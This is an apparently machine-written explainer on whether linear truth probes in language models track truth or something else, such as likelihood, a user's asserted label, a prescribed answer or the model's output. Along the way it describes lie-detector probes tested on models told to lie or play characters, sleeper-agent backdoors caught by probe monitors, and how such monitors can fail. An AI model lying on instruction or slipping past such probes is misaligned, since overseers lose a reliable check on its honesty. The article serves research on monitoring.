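# Do truth probes read what a language model believes, or what its prompt asserts?

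## What a truth probe reads, and the labels it can confuse

A truth probe is a small classifier that scores a statement as true or false using a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. Most probes are linear, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Researchers choose the weights using statements they already know to be true or false. They then apply the probe to text whose truth they do not know, or where they suspect that the model's answer differs from what the model takes to be true. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where such a probe would let overseers check a model's honesty without relying on what the model says.

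But a probe can score well without tracking truth, because most true sentences in an ordinary test set are also probable text, sentences the model would endorse if asked, and answers a cooperative assistant ought to give. A probe that tracks any of these properties will look like a truth probe until someone tests it on true sentences that lack the property or false sentences that have it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

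A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually a few thousand entries long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The models that Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probed have between 28 and 64 layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already there. The running total is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

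$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

Here $h_0$ holds the initial token vectors, $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_k$ is the stream inside layer $k$ after attention adds its output.

A truth probe typically takes as input the residual stream at one layer and one token position. In the models discussed here, attention lets each position draw on everything before it, so the vector at a sentence's final full stop can carry information about the whole sentence and about earlier parts of the prompt, such as a user's opinion or an instruction three paragraphs back.

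The position a probe reads matters. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read the punctuation at the end of a statement, before anyone has asked the model anything. Jayabahu reads the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, so the vector there also contains whatever the model is about to output. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, fit their own probe on the marker that closes the assistant's turn, which is the same token in every sample and has little meaning of its own.

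### Two ways to fit a probe

Let $x$ be an activation vector and $y$ its label, 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Logistic regression gives each statement the score

$$p(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The fit picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

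$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\,\big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first part grows when the probe confidently scores a statement on the wrong side. The second part, which is common but optional, keeps the weights small. Small weights help because there are often few training examples. For instance, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fitted their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, fewer than the number of coordinates in the vectors of the larger of their two main models.

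Difference of means needs no optimisation. With $\mu^+$ the average activation over true statements and $\mu^-$ the average over false ones, the direction and the score are

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

after subtracting the overall mean from the data. Marks and Tegmark, who reported an early truth direction in the Llama-2 models, call this a mass-mean probe. In either method the truth direction is the line in activation space along which the probe scores statements, given by $w$ or by $\theta$.

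Difference of means and logistic regression can return different directions from the same data. Suppose an activation had only two coordinates, truth shifted only the first, and the coordinates had equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 among statements with the same truth value. The class averages would differ only in the first coordinate, so difference of means would return a direction along $(1, 0)$. Logistic regression would separate the statements better by subtracting some of the second coordinate, which cancels variation in the first that is unrelated to truth. For bell-shaped clusters with the same covariance $\Sigma$, its direction is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\theta$ is the difference between the class averages. In this example, that direction is $(1, -0.8)$. The correction improves accuracy on similar data but can reduce it on a new kind of prompt, where the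 two coordinates may no longer be correlated in the same way.

After fitting a probe, researchers can freeze its weights and apply it under new conditions, or refit it for each condition. A frozen probe's score changes only if the activations change, while a refitted probe's score can also change because its weights are different.

### AUROC, and scores below one half

Most of the results here are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive item above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement at 0.9 scores higher than all three false ones, and the true statements at 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The true statement therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible true-false pairs, which gives an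 AUROC of about 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to all six would not change it. This is useful because chat formatting alone shifts a probe's scores up or down, as Sturgeon and colleagues note.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A lower AUROC is an inversion, in which the probe tends to rank false items above true ones. An AUROC of 0.1 is as informative as 0.9, since reversing the sign of the scores turns one into the other. So an inverted probe does not by itself show that the model has lost or hidden the truth. AUROC also depends on which labels the scores are measured against. With the opposite labels, the six scores above would give an AUROC of 0.22.

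### Six labels for one sentence

The most obvious thing a truth probe could read is whether a statement is true in the world. Marks and Tegmark consider only simple factual statements that nobody disputes, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot use their data to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

A model's belief is what the model itself takes to be true, and researchers have to infer it. Von Klinski and colleagues define a "default belief" as the position that a model gives consistently in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, with no incentive to lie. They check it by sampling five answers to each question, then discard every question on which the assistant disagrees with the facts. That suits their purpose, but it makes belief and truth coincide on every remaining question. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for truth-probe scores together with behaviour,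 such as whether a model defends a claim under challenge, and they warn that the probe may be tracking coherence or likelihood instead. Because their definition includes the probe's score, only the behaviour can serve as independent evidence that the probe reads belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use by the model. Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone; according to the paper, many internal structures will probably pass as roughly coherent.

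Text likelihood is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text as a continuation. It is usually higher for true sentences, but negation can break this pattern. Marks and Tegmark found that Llama-2-70B ranks "France" above every other country as the continuation of "The city of Paris is not in". The association between Paris and France affects the ranking more than the word "not" does.

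The asserted label is the answer or truth value given in the prompt by a user, a worked example, a quoted passage or a character. The prescribed answer is the one the task requires, which is normally the true answer but is a false one when the model is told to lie.

The last label is the model's actual output, which differs from the prescribed answer whenever the model errs or disobeys. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests whether truth probes merely repeat this output. For each model, the test keeps the half of the items on which the model is most confident and compares the probe's ranking of them with a ranking by the model's own confidence in "yes" or "no". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models answered 39% of these confident items wrongly. The probe had a higher AUROC than the output for every model, by a median of 0.18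 or 0.30 depending on how the probe was fitted. On Marks and Tegmark's simpler statements, the logistic probe did better than the output for all fifteen models and the difference-of-means probe did better for eleven. These results are evidence against the probes merely copying the output, but they don't help rule out the other labels.

In a contrary case, Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct, froze it, and had a user ask the questions again. Where the model kept its wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. This is better explained by the probe tracking the answer the model keeps than by it tracking truth. The result held for that model on unseen questions and had some support in Llama-3-8B, but not in four other models.

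The versions below use the sentence "The city of Paris is not in France" to show how the labels can differ. The first contains only the sentence. In the second, a user says the sentence is certainly true and asks whether it is true or false. The third contains the same question without the user's opinion, plus an instruction to give the wrong answer.

| Label | Alone | After a user who affirms it | Under an instruction to answer falsely |
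|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the world | false | false | false |
| Model belief (inferred) | false | false, unless the user has changed it | false |
| Text likelihood of the ending "France" | high, as for a true sentence | presumably still high | presumably still high |
| Asserted label | none | true | none |
| Prescribed answer | none | "false" | "true" |
| Actual output | none | "false", or "true" if the model gives way | "true" if the model complies |

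If a probe gives the sentence a high score in the second version, the score could reflect either the user's claim or the likely ending. Having the user deny the sentence separates the two, because the asserted label becomes false while "France" stays as likely as before. In the third version, the score could reflect either the prescribed answer or the model's output, which differ only on trials where the model disobeys. The answer, like the sentence, also has a likelihood, and the instruction changes it. When von Klinski and colleagues built questions of this kind, the false but obedient answer received more than 99% of the probability shared between "yes" and "no".

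The truth and belief labels for the sentence are the same in all three columns, assuming the user has not changed what the model believes. No prompt about Paris is likely to separate the two labels in a competent model. Separating them requires testing the model on facts it has wrong, or on false claims that someone has trained into it.

### When labels agree, the fit cannot choose

If two labels agree on every example used to fit a probe, we cannot tell from the fit which label the probe reads. Telling them apart requires conflict cases, which are items on which the labels disagree.

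A fitting procedure receives a set of activations and a column of ones and zeros. If every prompt in the set calls for an honest answer, the "true" column and the "prescribed answer" column are identical, so logistic regression minimises the same expression with either column, and difference of means subtracts the same averages. Both labels therefore produce the same probe, and the researcher decides whether to call it a truth probe. Jayabahu calls this situation perfect aliasing.

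The labels did not determine how the resulting probe behaves on conflict cases, so its behavior there depends on incidental matters such as the wording of the prompts or the layer. Jayabahu gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, in which two probes fitted under different system prompts both classified held-out honest-answer examples perfectly. On the same set of trials that called for a false answer, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 against the truth and the second had 0.986.

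Testing a probe on a held-out random fifth of its own dataset, as Marks and Tegmark do, shows that the probe has not simply memorised its examples. It cannot show whether the probe tracks truth or the prescribed answer if the two agree throughout the training data, because the held-out fifth comes from the same templates and they agree there too. The control task that Barez and colleagues recommend does not solve this problem either. It fits a second probe to random labels and subtracts that probe's accuracy from the first one's, which exposes a probe flexible enough to learn anything. A probe that follows text likelihood or prescribed answers still passes, because those are not random.

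A test set can hide the problem even when it looks very different from the fitting data. Von Klinski and colleagues collected truthful answers from models acting as a helpful assistant and false answers from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther, so the system prompt alone predicts the label perfectly. One earlier probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", scored 0.901 on Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers put both the truthful and the false answers under the character's prompt, its score fell to 0.328.

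The remedy is to include conflict cases in the fitting data as well as the test data. This rules out only the labels that the new cases contradict. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on three tests that set truth against likelihood, against a character's belief, and against obedience to an instruction. But it scored only 0.171 when both kinds of answer shared the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounders to find.

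### Decodable, read, used

Three questions about the Paris sentence are easy to confuse: whether any linear probe can recover its falsity from the activations, whether the particular probe being used tracks its falsity or some other label, and whether the model uses that information when it answers. The answers can differ. Jayabahu found layers in which one probe inverted while another, fitted with conflict cases, recovered the truth perfectly. Truth was therefore decodable in those layers, but the first probe did not measure it.

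The question of use calls for an intervention. Barez and colleagues describe two. One removes from an activation $h$ its component along the probe's direction $w$,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

and lets the model carry on from there. If the model used to answer "false" about Paris and now answers at random, the component mattered. If nothing changes, the model may be ignoring the component or may hold the same information elsewhere, so a null result settles little. The other intervention, activation patching, copies the component from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and checks whether the answer moves towards "true".

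Such tests often find a gap between what can be decoded from a model and what affects its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on a vision model trained to count objects. The count was easy to decode from the object positions in the final layer, but changing it there had no effect on the output. It was hard to decode from those positions in the middle layers, where changing it did affect the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that Qwen3 14B often encodes a word's category in a form that a linear map can recover, but the directions involved only weakly control the words it predicts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into separate features and deletes some of them. Deleting features that both the probe and the model's output depended on flipped the output far more often than deleting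 the same number that only the probe depended on. None of these three results concerns truth. Marks and Tegmark did intervene along truth directions, and the difference-of-means direction shifted the model's verdicts more than the other probes' directions in seven of eight conditions, although the probes classified about equally well.

A monitor can work even if the model makes no causal use of the direction it reads, because the monitor only has to detect the behaviour reliably. Barez and colleagues support this point with an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction derived from yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues explain that triggered and ordinary activations were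 so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The high score is therefore little evidence that the direction represented danger, and a poor reason to trust the monitor on a model whose two kinds of activation are closer together.

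## Separating truth from probable text

In 2023 Marks and Tegmark built two control datasets to check whether their probes of the Llama-2 models were only detecting how likely the text was. One contains texts that vary in likelihood but state no facts. The other contains negated sentences, in which the true ones are mostly the improbable ones.

### Likely text without facts

Marks and Tegmark built their "likely" dataset from 10,000 texts written by LLaMA-13B, which is one generation older than the models they probed. They had it write freely for up to 100 tokens, and for the final token they took either its top choice, labelled likely, or its hundredth, labelled unlikely. For example, text from a market report on sweaters that ends with "the latent demand outlook for" is labelled likely, while a programmer's question that ends with "I have installed python 3.7 together" is labelled unlikely.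 The labels have nothing to do with truth, so a probe fitted on them should learn likelihood.

Marks and Tegmark then applied such probes to factual statements. The probes were accurate on Spanish translations such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false), where true sentences are nearly always more probable than false ones. On sets where truth and probability are negatively correlated, the probes did worse than chance. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models linearly represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

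This shows that a likelihood direction makes a poor truth direction, but it doesn't rule out that a truth direction also tracks likelihood. The "likely" probes contain no truth component, so they would fail on the same sets even if a truth probe's score were a mixture of truth and likelihood.

The "likely" texts also vary how predictable the final token is, often in mid-sentence, while a truth probe is applied at the full stop after a complete statement. This mismatch could explain chance accuracy on factual sentences. It doesn't easily explain accuracy below chance, since the probe must then be picking up something in those sentences that correlates negatively with truth.

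### Negated sentences as conflict cases

Negated statements can test whether a truth probe tracks truth or probable text. Marks and Tegmark inserted "not" into their statements about cities and translations, then correlated each statement's truth value with the log probability that Llama-2-70B gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations with the original statements, but −0.63 and −0.89 with the negated ones. A true negated statement can be one that few people would write, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe.'"

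A probe that read only likelihood would invert on the negated sets. To see how much a probe proves by passing, let $t$ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, let $\ell$ be +1 for a probable sentence and −1 for an improbable one, and suppose the probe's score is

$$s = a\,t + b\,\ell$$

with $a$ and $b$ both positive. If likelihood always agreed with truth in ordinary sentences and always opposed it in negated ones, the score would be $(a+b)\,t$ on the first and $(a-b)\,t$ on the second. Good accuracy on negated sentences therefore shows that $a$ is larger than $b$. It does not show that $b$ is zero. Measuring $b$ would take sentences with the same truth value and different likelihoods, such as "Paris is not in Germany" and "Paris is not in Mongolia", and a comparison of their scores.

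Adding negated sentences to the fitting data reduces $b$, and the correlations can be used to estimate roughly how much. When half the sentences are true, the average of a feature that correlates with truth at $r$ differs by $2r$ standard deviations between true and false sentences. For likelihood, this difference is 1.70 in the city sentences and −1.26 in the negated ones. If likelihood varies equally in the two sets, pooling equal numbers of both reduces the difference to 0.22. A difference-of-means probe fitted on the pooled data would therefore pick up about an eighth as much likelihood as one fitted on the city sentences alone.

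Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, added a control for the wording of the statements. Garg fitted classifiers to short runs of words and letters, without a language model, and applied them unchanged to a second dataset. Their accuracy is a wording-only floor, the score achievable by learning only which words went with which label. The table compares these floors with the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark published for difference-of-means probes; guessing would give 0.50.

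| Fitted on | Tested on | Correlation of truth and log probability in the test set | Wording only | Llama-2-13B probe | Llama-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | −0.89 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities | Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | not reported | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

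The top row is the best evidence in the Llama-2 work that a truth probe can detect more than likelihood. The topic changes, the wording doesn't help the probe, and a probe that followed likelihood would score far below 0.50. The second row is weaker evidence of this, though it looks just as impressive, because a probe that had somehow learned likelihood from the number sentences would also do well on translations.

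The third row shows the result of fitting a probe without negated sentences. The Llama-2-70B probe got only 37% of negated city sentences right, so its high score on ordinary sentences had hidden the fact that "not" reverses the feature it reads. The wording-only floor is 0.35 for a more trivial reason. Garg's selected classifier had memorised some city-country pairs, and each pair reappears in the negated set with the opposite label. A linear classifier on the same words scored 0.47, near chance. A difference-of-means probe has little capacity to memorise pairs, so its reversed labels more likely come from the model's own association between a city and its country.

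In the bottom row, a classifier can learn that sentences beginning with a high number tend to be true, but this rule reverses when "larger" becomes "smaller". The 13B probe did little better than such a classifier. A classifier that uses only wording also scores 0.97 to 0.99 when fitted and tested within either number set, so a high probe score there is very little evidence that the probe detects truth.

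The floors test whether a probe relies on wording, and the negated sets help test whether it relies on likelihood. A word classifier fitted on a few thousand labelled sentences has no estimate of how probable a sentence is, so a probe that beats it could still be tracking likelihood. A probe could in principle pass the negated sets using wording. The top row is convincing because it meets both tests.

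### Why a frozen probe inverts under "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already found that negation could make a truth probe fail. They rebuilt a probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. When trained on affirmative statements about other topics, the probe classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts. Adding the affirmative versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

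Levinstein and Herrmann inferred that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the fitting data but not much beyond it. That seems right for these probes, but the added negations made up only about 3% of the fitting data, so a probe could still fit the data well by relying on a cue that worked on the rest.

Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a geometric explanation. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace, along one direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones. Both are combinations of a general truth direction $t_G$ and a polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$. Let $\tau$ be +1 for true and −1 for false, and let $p$ be +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. Leaving out everything else in the activation $x$,

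$$x \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average. True and false affirmative statements then differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, and true and false negated statements by $2(t_G - t_P)$. If we fit a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements and freeze it, the gap between its average scores (before squashing) for true and false negated statements is

$$4\,(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = 4\,\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\big)$$

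The probe therefore inverts whenever its polarity-sensitive part, $t_P$, is longer than its general part. Fitting the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves the general direction.

The product $\tau p$ is +1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and also for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. Its sign depends on whether the city and country belong together, whatever the sentence asserts about them. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a feature like this, which they called "close association", and in these sentences it is nearly the same as whether the ending is probable. So on simple city sentences, separating $t_G$ from $t_P$ should also remove most of the effect of likelihood.

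The formula also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in Llama-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city sentences was opposite to the one for their negations, as it would be if $t_P$ dominated. Further up, the two directions became perpendicular, which happens when $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long, and in later layers they aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like association and only later something more abstract.

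The classifier by Bürger and colleagues, which uses both directions, labelled 94% of simple statements correctly. It also detected lies that models told in 52 more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. When asked, one of the researchers said they could not rule out that $t_G$ is itself a combination of other features, since they could not test every change of setting. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds, across 16 models, that a direction fitted to recognise true statements is not the exact opposite of one fitted to recognise false statements, so one line through activation space may be too simple even for statements without negation.

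Researchers have since disagreed about whether the fault lies in the probe or the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to inconsistency within weaker models, though they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) blame the trained probe. When they refitted a non-linear probe on negated statements instead of freezing it, its AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B stayed as high as before.

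Both results are compatible with the geometry above. A model can encode the truth of negated statements clearly enough for a refitted probe to detect it, but along a direction that a frozen probe misses.

### Steering with the likelihood direction

Marks and Tegmark's hardest result to explain comes from intervening on the model. They gave it two translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a third to label. While the model processed the third statement, they added a probe's direction to the activations at its last word and full stop, or subtracted it, and recorded how the balance between "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved. With $PD$ for the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", they scored the effect on false statements as

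$$\frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

where $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ are the averages for true and false statements without intervention and $PD^-_*$ is the average for false statements with it. A score of 0 means no effect. At 1, the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. A matching score covers the change from true to false.

In Llama-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from cities and negated cities scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. The direction from the "likely" texts scored 0.70 and 0.54. This was better than the 0.26 and 0.53 for the direction from the two number sets, even though probes fitted on those sets classify translations almost perfectly. In Llama-2-70B, the "likely" direction scored 0.68 and 0.27, compared with 0.81 and 0.95 for cities and negated cities.

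Marks and Tegmark point out that they measured all of this on unnegated translations, where truth and log probability correlate at 0.95. Pushing the model towards "probable" could well have the same effect there as pushing it towards "true". But logistic regression, fitted on the same "likely" texts, gave a direction that scored only 0.05 and 0.08 in the 13B model. The feature that best separates likely endings from unlikely ones is therefore probably not what changes the verdict. Difference of means includes every average difference between the two groups, and one of those may affect the verdict, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open.

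Repeating the intervention on negated translations would help distinguish truth from association. If the "likely" direction encodes association, and the model applies the "not" after the point of intervention, adding that direction should push the verdict towards "FALSE", whereas adding a truth direction should still push it towards "TRUE". The steering results show that these directions affect the model's verdict, but without that test they are weak evidence about which label a direction encodes.

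### "True" or "commonly believed"

Likelihood is one of several properties that a probe could track instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list others that would have fit their data equally well, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". They argue that training a supervised probe requires sentences that people can label with confidence. This excludes the disputed, ambiguous or unverifiable claims that would separate truth from what people accept. Better data can rule out some of these alternatives to truth, but in their view not all.

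Negated sentences can separate truth from likely text, but not from what humans believe. For example, "The city of Paris is not in Canada" is improbable text, but everyone believes it. *How well do truth probes generalise*, a report on about 1,500 probes in Llama-2-13B-chat, used TruthfulQA, which includes likely-sounding misconceptions, to test whether probes measure more than likelihood. Of the probes that generalised well to other datasets, 94.6% appeared to do so. In the comments, the report's author and one of the researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* agreed about this limit of negated sentences. The report's author also doubted that TruthfulQA could separate truth from human belief.

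One might hope to avoid the problem by doing without labels. Contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues (2022), takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ and looks for a probe $p$ that minimises

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term requires the two scores to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving both sentences 0.5. But a probe that gives 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one also brings the expression to zero. Burns and colleagues normalise the two groups of activations separately to prevent this. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method with that normalisation, the probe still separated affirmative sentences from negated ones. Its scores at the last layer averaged 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, while accuracy over their runs stayed between 50%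 and 57%.

A better normalisation might hide the "not" from the probe, but Levinstein and Herrmann's objection would remain. The probabilities that a claim is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1, so this kind of coherence cannot single out truth.

### Truth signals in unfamiliar text

Likelihood can affect a truth probe without being the label it reads. Haller and colleagues altered true and false statements in the same ways, adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each altered set was by its perplexity,

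$$\mathrm{PPL}(u) = \exp\Big\{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\Big\}$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, they confirmed that perplexity tracks how often a statement's word sequences occur in that data.

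Haller and colleagues fitted new probes for every altered set, more than 2,000 across ten models from four families. On unaltered simple statements, a linear probe, a non-linear probe and asking the model directly all reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three scores fell as perplexity rose, and the score from asking the model fell fastest. Restricting a multiple-choice set to questions that the model normally answers correctly did not slow the decline. The largest model tested, Llama 3.1 70B, lost separability fastest under the non-linear probe, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost it most slowly.

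This does not mean that the probes were tracking likelihood, because the alterations apply to true and false statements alike. The alterations made it harder for any probe to separate the two. Haller and colleagues conclude that models hold knowledge in a brittle form, tied to familiar phrasing. A more modest explanation would be that typos make a sentence harder to understand, and a model cannot represent the truth of a claim it has misread. Perplexity cannot fully explain the drop either, because translation hardly raised it but hurt probe performance more than the other changes did, although errors by the translation software may have contributed. Whatever the cause, a probe validated on cleanly written sentences may do much worse on careless ones.

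### Recall without truth

The opposite case is an error that matches an association the model has learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of factual error. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", which is a guess. A model that completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago" is drawing on a real association, but Chicago is not his birthplace.

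Cheang and colleagues sorted a model's errors into two kinds by blocking attention from the subject's name and measuring how far the model's predictions moved. They called an error "associated" if the predictions moved more than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. On 12,293 questions, Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. A probe on the last token of the question, fitted separately for each comparison, distinguished correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, and from associated errors with an AUROC of 0.69. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63.

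Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether the answer is true. They acknowledge that associated errors resemble correct answers partly because they selected those errors for their strong dependence on the subject. They also disrupted the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, and found a similar pattern of effects for associated errors and correct answers. Still, the probe scored 0.69, which is better than chance, while the probability of the answer scored 0.49 on the same comparison, which is no better than chance. The probe therefore detected a little information that answer likelihood missed, which is also the reason to control for answer likelihood when comparing a probe with a model's self-judgement. The probe read only the final layer, so earlier layers may hold more.

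These errors also come closer than the negated sentences to separating truth from belief. If the model really believes Obama was born in Chicago, a probe that reads its beliefs should score that answer as true, so a probe that seems to fail at detecting truth would be correctly detecting belief. But Cheang and colleagues classified only one answer per question, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. This doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer to a rephrased question or defend it when challenged.

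## A named person's opinion inserted in the prompt

Instead of negating a statement, a test can leave the text unchanged and add a person's opinion of it to the prompt. If the opinion is chosen at random, it will be wrong about half the time, and those cases show whether the probe follows the text or the person. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran this test in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) on three label-free methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two simpler ones. Levinstein and Herrmann had found CCS unreliable under negation.

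### How contrast-consistent search works

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) designed CCS for questions that people may label incorrectly. A supervised probe can learn those mistakes along with the truth. CCS instead uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to the same question. Burns and colleagues argued that a model's representation of truth must be consistent with this fact, and that few other features would be.

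For a film review, CCS starts from a contrast pair. The text $x^+$ is the review followed by the statement that its sentiment is "positive", and $x^-$ is the same text ending in "negative". One of the two statements is true. CCS runs the model on both texts and records the activations $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$ at the last token.

These vectors differ partly because the texts end in different words. To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtract from each vector the average for its ending:

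$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

A linear probe $p$ then scores the normalised vectors. Of the two terms in the CCS loss, the consistency term, $[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))]^2$, makes the scores add up to 1, and the confidence term, $\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$, rules out the trivial solution of 0.5 for everything. The probe's answer to question $q$ combines both scores,

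$$\tilde p(q) = \tfrac12\big[p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)\big]$$

and a value above 0.5 means "positive", or possibly "negative", because the loss doesn't settle which. Burns and colleagues score both readings and keep the more accurate one, so an accuracy of 50% is the worst possible result.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression fitted with labels. In one model, CCS kept its accuracy when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions.

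### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem addresses the claim that few other features fit. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. The probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$ has the lowest possible loss, zero, and its answer is always $h(q)$.

Suppose two reviews both praise their films, but a character called Alice thinks the first is positive and the second is negative. Let $h$ be 1 when Alice's opinion is "positive" and 0 when it is "negative".

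| | Review 1 | Review 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the review | positive | positive |
| Alice's opinion | positive, $h=1$ | negative, $h=0$ |
| $p(x^+)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $p(x^-)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Consistency term | $[1-(1-0)]^2=0$ | $[0-(1-1)]^2=0$ |
| Confidence term | $\min\{1,0\}^2=0$ | $\min\{0,1\}^2=0$ |
| Answer $\tilde p(q)$ | $\tfrac12(1+1-0)=1$, "positive" | $\tfrac12(0+1-1)=0$, "negative" |

The probe gets the second review wrong and still has a perfect loss. The general proof is the same table with more columns.

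A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. If a probe gives a pair the scores 0.9 and 0.2, replacing them with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged, provided the confidence term is corrected to treat scores near 1 like scores near 0. Reversing the answers to a suitable set of questions turns any probe into one that predicts any chosen feature.

As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the theorems show only that such probes exist. Training might never find them, and they might not be expressible as linear probes. For example, the rule $h$ could be set by a coin toss for each review, and no weighted sum of activations will predict the tosses for new reviews. Burns and colleagues could therefore still be right in practice, if truth were the only prominent linear feature that reverses between the two halves of a pair.

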